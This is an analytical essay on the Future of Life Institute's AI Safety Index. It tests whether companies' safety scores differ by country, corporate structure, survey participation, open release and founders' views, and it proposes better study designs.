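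The overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which are on a scale of 0 to 4.3, show how serious the problem is. The table gives the scores from the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. Google DeepMind counts as American because Alphabet owns it.

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
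| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | – | No |

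In the summer edition, the American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one letter grade. But the American scores span 2.01 points, almost twice that gap, and xAI scores below two of the three Chinese companies. Country accounts for about 43% of the variation among these eight companies, and the rest is between companies from the same country.

### Could the gap be chance?

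A permutation test asks how often a gap this large would appear if nationality had nothing to do with the scores. Take the eight American and Chinese scores, ignore where the companies come from, and pick any three to play the part of the Chinese group. There are 56 ways to do this, and only three of them give an average of 0.74 or less:

- DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba Cloud (0.66);
- DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai (0.67);
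- DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (0.74), the real Chinese group.

Three out of 56 is 5.4%. Also counting equally large gaps in the other direction makes it five out of 56, or 8.9%. The winter scores give two out of 56, or 3.6%, although the gap was smaller then (0.83 points). Researchers often treat a result below 5% as convincing, but with so few companies, a change in one score can move the figure across that threshold.

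The test shuffles only the companies' nationality labels, so it tests for differences by country. Testing structure requires grouping the companies by structure, and the result then depends on the date at which they are classified, as it did for the information-sharing grades. The table adds Mistral and counts only gaps in the same direction as the observed one.

| Grouping | Higher average | Gap | Groupings with a gap at least as large |
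|---|---|---|---|
| Five American and three Chinese companies | American | 1.04 | 3 of 56 (5.4%) |
| Structure in early June: six competitive private companies and three hybrids | Competitive private | 0.80 | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Structure in December: five hybrids and four competitive private companies | Hybrid | 0.35 | 34 of 126 (27%) |

The last two rows use the same scores, so relabelling Anthropic and OpenAI was enough to reverse the result. The early June grouping fits the date of the evidence better, but all three of its hybrids are Chinese, so it still largely compares countries.

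The Institute chose the companies by capability and region, so they aren't a random sample. It left out Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance, and including them could easily have changed the Chinese average. Companies from one country also share laws, investors and a pool of staff. If the cause is national, the test has only two independent observations, America and China, however many companies it includes.

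### Law and distance from the frontier

Differences in law could explain much of the gap between the countries, since Chinese rules cover content extensively and catastrophic risk only a little. But Anthropic and xAI face the same federal and Californian rules, so law can't explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI.

Regulation may also change how industrial structure affects safety. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, says that a lack of regulation lets competition override safety. Hausman's explanation for the improvement at American nuclear reactors similarly relied on a strict regulator. If both are right, the same five rivals might neglect safety under weak rules and improve it under strict ones.

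A company whose models trail the leaders has fewer dangerous capabilities to test for and attracts less attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21% for risk governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. All four companies are American, and Microsoft and Amazon have far more experience of ordinary corporate governance. One explanation the study offers is that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to publish detailed plans. Another is that Microsoft and Amazon haven't adapted their existing practices to AI, or haven't described them.

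Capability alone probably explains little of the gap between America and China. The two editions of the Index are about seven months apart, at least as long as the lag AISI found between Chinese and closed models at hacking. By the summer edition, Chinese models should have been roughly as capable as Anthropic's were in the winter edition, at least at hacking. Yet Anthropic scored 2.67 in the winter, three times what Z.ai scored in the summer. Relative position could still matter, because governments and journalists mostly watch whoever is ahead.

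### Income and open weights

Income does not predict the scores well. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba each earned many times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but all three score lower.

The kind of customer a company has may matter more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their data, models and users. The top three, led by IBM with 95, all sell mainly to businesses. But the index covers many subjects besides safety, and a company that values openness might also choose to sell to businesses.

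The effect of open release is harder to separate from that of country. The Institute credits four companies, the three Chinese ones and Mistral, with giving outside researchers access through open weights. Their scores average 0.64. The other five companies are all American, so any difference between the two groups' Index scores could come from open weights or from country.

Other evidence suggests that open release itself matters. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. This result is useful because it concerns what models do rather than what companies publish. It doesn't show whether open release made the models less safe or whether less careful companies are more likely to release weights.

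Adjusting for open release could also be a mistake. A company that has fallen behind may publish its weights to win users from the leaders. If so, open release is one way competition affects safety, and a study that held it constant would leave out part of that effect.

### Founders' beliefs and corporate control

Leaders' beliefs about AI risk fit their companies' safety scores well at the top and bottom of the ranking. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which ranks first, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, according to the Institute. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, which ranks last, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics".

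The pattern does not hold for the companies in between. The Institute also quotes Elon Musk telling a court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", yet xAI scores only 0.65. Z.ai's Peng Zhang is the only one of the nine chief executives to have signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and his company scores 0.88. Some leaders' views are also hard to discover. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so Liang Wenfeng's silence is weak evidence of what he believes.

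Corporate control overlaps with industrial structure, which includes who owns a developer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, gained the power to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share held for the seven founders would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else after the stock market listing. Together these arrangements should make it hard for outside shareholders to force cuts to safety spending, but they also leave a lot to the founders' judgement. The founders' share can't explain a score based on evidence from before June.

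OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit foundation. The two companies with these unusual arrangements have the two highest scores. Two companies picked at random from the nine would be the top two with a probability of 1 in 36 (2.8%), so corporate control does better than country on this kind of test.

That result is weaker than it looks, partly because company structure is one of the Index's 37 indicators, so part of the connection is built into the scores. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company and scores only 0.27 points below OpenAI. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, well before the winter edition, so that decision can't easily explain xAI's fall since that edition.

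Testing more explanations also makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. If six false explanations each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, at least one would pass 26% of the time.

### Bias in the scores

Whether a company answered the survey divides the scores even more neatly. All five companies that answered in 2026 score above all four that didn't. The two groups average 1.83 and 0.58, and this gap of 1.25 points is larger than the one between American and Chinese companies. Only one of the 126 ways to choose four of the nine companies picks out the four with the lowest scores.

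Answering the survey probably raises a company's score somewhat, but companies with good practices also have more reason to answer. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet their scores differ by only 0.01, so answering alone doesn't always raise a score much.

Language is another possible source of bias. Chinese companies publish much of their material in Chinese, and a mainly English-speaking team may miss some of it or misjudge its importance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 AI agents, found a safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese companies, compared with half of all 30, but it notes that the Chinese companies may not document their compliance publicly.

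Some criteria, such as reporting to a G7 scheme, also favor Western companies. Bias would still have to be very large to explain the whole gap, because the Chinese companies would need about one more letter grade in every domain, or two more in half of them, to match the American average.

A different index shows a smaller gap. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. Wan and colleagues put both Chinese companies in a middle group that averages 36 and also includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. They found that American companies scored only slightly higher than others overall. The two indexes could both be right, because transparency about training data isn't the same as care about catastrophic risk.

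Government ties can directly affect a company's Safety Index score. The summer edition added an indicator on military use, and reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". A company may therefore lose marks for working closely with its government, regardless of how this affects the rest of its safety work.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Comparing a company with itself over time rules out causes that stay the same, such as its nationality. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Meta's score rose by 0.22 points and xAI's fell by 0.52, taking xAI from 0.07 points ahead of Meta to 0.67 behind. That swing of 0.74 points is about 70% of the gap between America and China, although neither company changed its type. Both are American, compete in the private sector, answer to a powerful founder and face the same new California law.

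Companies of the same type can move far apart within seven months, but the comparison doesn't establish why Meta and xAI did. Meta reorganised its AI leadership in 2025 and published a fuller safety framework. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of minors.

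Meta also started answering the survey, and xAI stopped. The information-sharing domain, where the survey counts directly, gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Meta rose from D- to D+ in that domain, and xAI fell from C to D. The Institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter, so each change could represent a range of scores. Averaged over the six domains, these changes account for 0.05 to 0.17 points of Meta's 0.22-point overall gain and 0.12 to 0.21 points of xAI's 0.52-point loss. The survey is only one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, although its answers can also affect reviewers' opinions in other domains. The change in who answered could therefore account for a good part of Meta's rise, but probably not for most of xAI's fall.

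The Institute also changed its method between the editions. It added two indicators on current harms, and two of its eight reviewers left while one new reviewer joined. The six other companies graded both times lost 0.17 points on average. If stricter grading caused that drop, Meta's real improvement was closer to 0.39 points and xAI's real decline was closer to 0.35 points.

### Mistral's last place

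Mistral, a private competitor based in the EU, shows that neither private competition nor strict law on paper guarantees good safety practice.

Mistral's score is only weak evidence that European law fails. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence. American companies that offer their models in Europe face the same law, so the law doesn't explain why Mistral's score differs from theirs.

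Several other causes could also explain Mistral's low score. It releases open weights, its chief executive dismisses extreme risk, it ignored the survey, and it is some distance from the frontier. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral's newest model scored below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. With one company and one edition, we can't tell which of these causes matters most. We also can't tell from the low score whether Mistral would have done even less without the law.

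### American developers before and after June 2026

The American government's interventions are the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes one cause for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their founders, headquarters and main investors while their ties to government became much closer. Hiscott and colleagues describe a wait for GPT-5.6, which is good evidence that government involvement can delay a release.

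It is much harder to show that the interventions made the companies do more safety work of their own. Some of their caution came earlier. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, and on 8 June, a few days before the order against Fable 5, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Later changes, such as OpenAI's stricter alignment tests, followed serious hacking incidents and a rapid increase in capability. Anyone who simply compared spring with autumn would attribute the effects of all these events to the government.

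A difference-in-differences comparison like Hausman's would help. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic and OpenAI tested models for an average of 20 days before June and 34 days afterwards, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI went from 18 days to 25. The first group's average rose by 14 days and the second's by 7. If both averages would have changed by the same amount without the interventions, the interventions added the extra 7 days.

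That estimate would probably be too low. Meta and xAI could see what had happened to Anthropic and may have become more careful to avoid the same treatment, which would shrink the difference between the groups. All five companies also signed the White House accord in September, so the government's new role affected every American company in the Index.

Incident counts will also be hard to compare over time, because the government reporting system that Hashim and Irwin describe may raise the number of recorded incidents even if models cause no more harm than before.

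### A study that could isolate structure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that competition between developers crosses borders. The number of rivals is especially hard to study because all nine companies in the Index compete in much the same world market. Comparing them at one moment can't reveal how the number of rivals affects safety investment, because that number hardly varies between them.

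Pressure from rivals varies from month to month. A study could record how long each company tests each model, then compare cases in which a close rival unexpectedly released a better model during testing with cases in which none did. Comparing each company only with itself would hold its founders, ownership and nationality constant. The study would have to exclude releases that rivals had announced in advance, because a company could plan its tests around them. It would also have to include models that companies abandoned, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, or it would miss the cases in which testing had its greatest effect.

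The number of releases needed depends on how much testing times normally vary. If σ is their standard deviation and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect, each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² releases for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 15 days and a difference of 10 days, that is 36 releases per group, or 72 in all. Nine developers with four releases a year each would provide them in two years. Detecting a difference of 5 days would take about eight years, by which time the industry would probably have changed a great deal.

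This design would measure short-term competitive pressure but not the effect of ownership. To study ownership, researchers need companies whose owners change while the laws governing them stay the same. DeepSeek is a promising case because state investors supplied a much larger share of its second funding round than of its first. Researchers could compare how its safety work changes after October 2026 with how safety work changes at Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. But the state may have chosen DeepSeek because its models were becoming more important, and the new money also pays for more chips. One case wouldn't be enough to separate these effects from the effect of ownership.

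The Index doesn't grade state-directed champions, so they need a different comparison. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's models could be matched with equally capable models from Chinese companies, even if their release dates differ. That would hold law and language roughly constant while ownership varied.

All these comparisons would need much better data than companies now publish:

- the dates and results of every safety test, including tests of models that were never released;
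- staff hours and computing power spent on safety, under one definition, plus testing that governments or donors paid for;
- each developer's shareholders, voting rights and government contracts, with the dates of any changes;
- every occasion on which a government delayed or blocked a release;
- results from one set of tests that the same outsiders run on every model.

Outsiders' tests are especially important because they don't reward a company for writing good documents. Researchers could also measure the bias in expert grades directly. Half of a panel would grade the original evidence, and the other half would grade a version translated into one language with the companies' names removed. If Chinese companies did better when reviewers couldn't identify them, the difference would be an estimate of the bias.

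Researchers should publish their definitions and classification of developers before they see any results, so that they can't choose labels to fit those results.

American data may be the easiest to collect, since Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access and the White House accord calls for independent auditors. These evaluators and auditors could share confidential records with researchers on the condition that they publish only the combined results. Much of the Chinese data is in filings that regulators keep private, so comparing countries would also require the Chinese government's cooperation.
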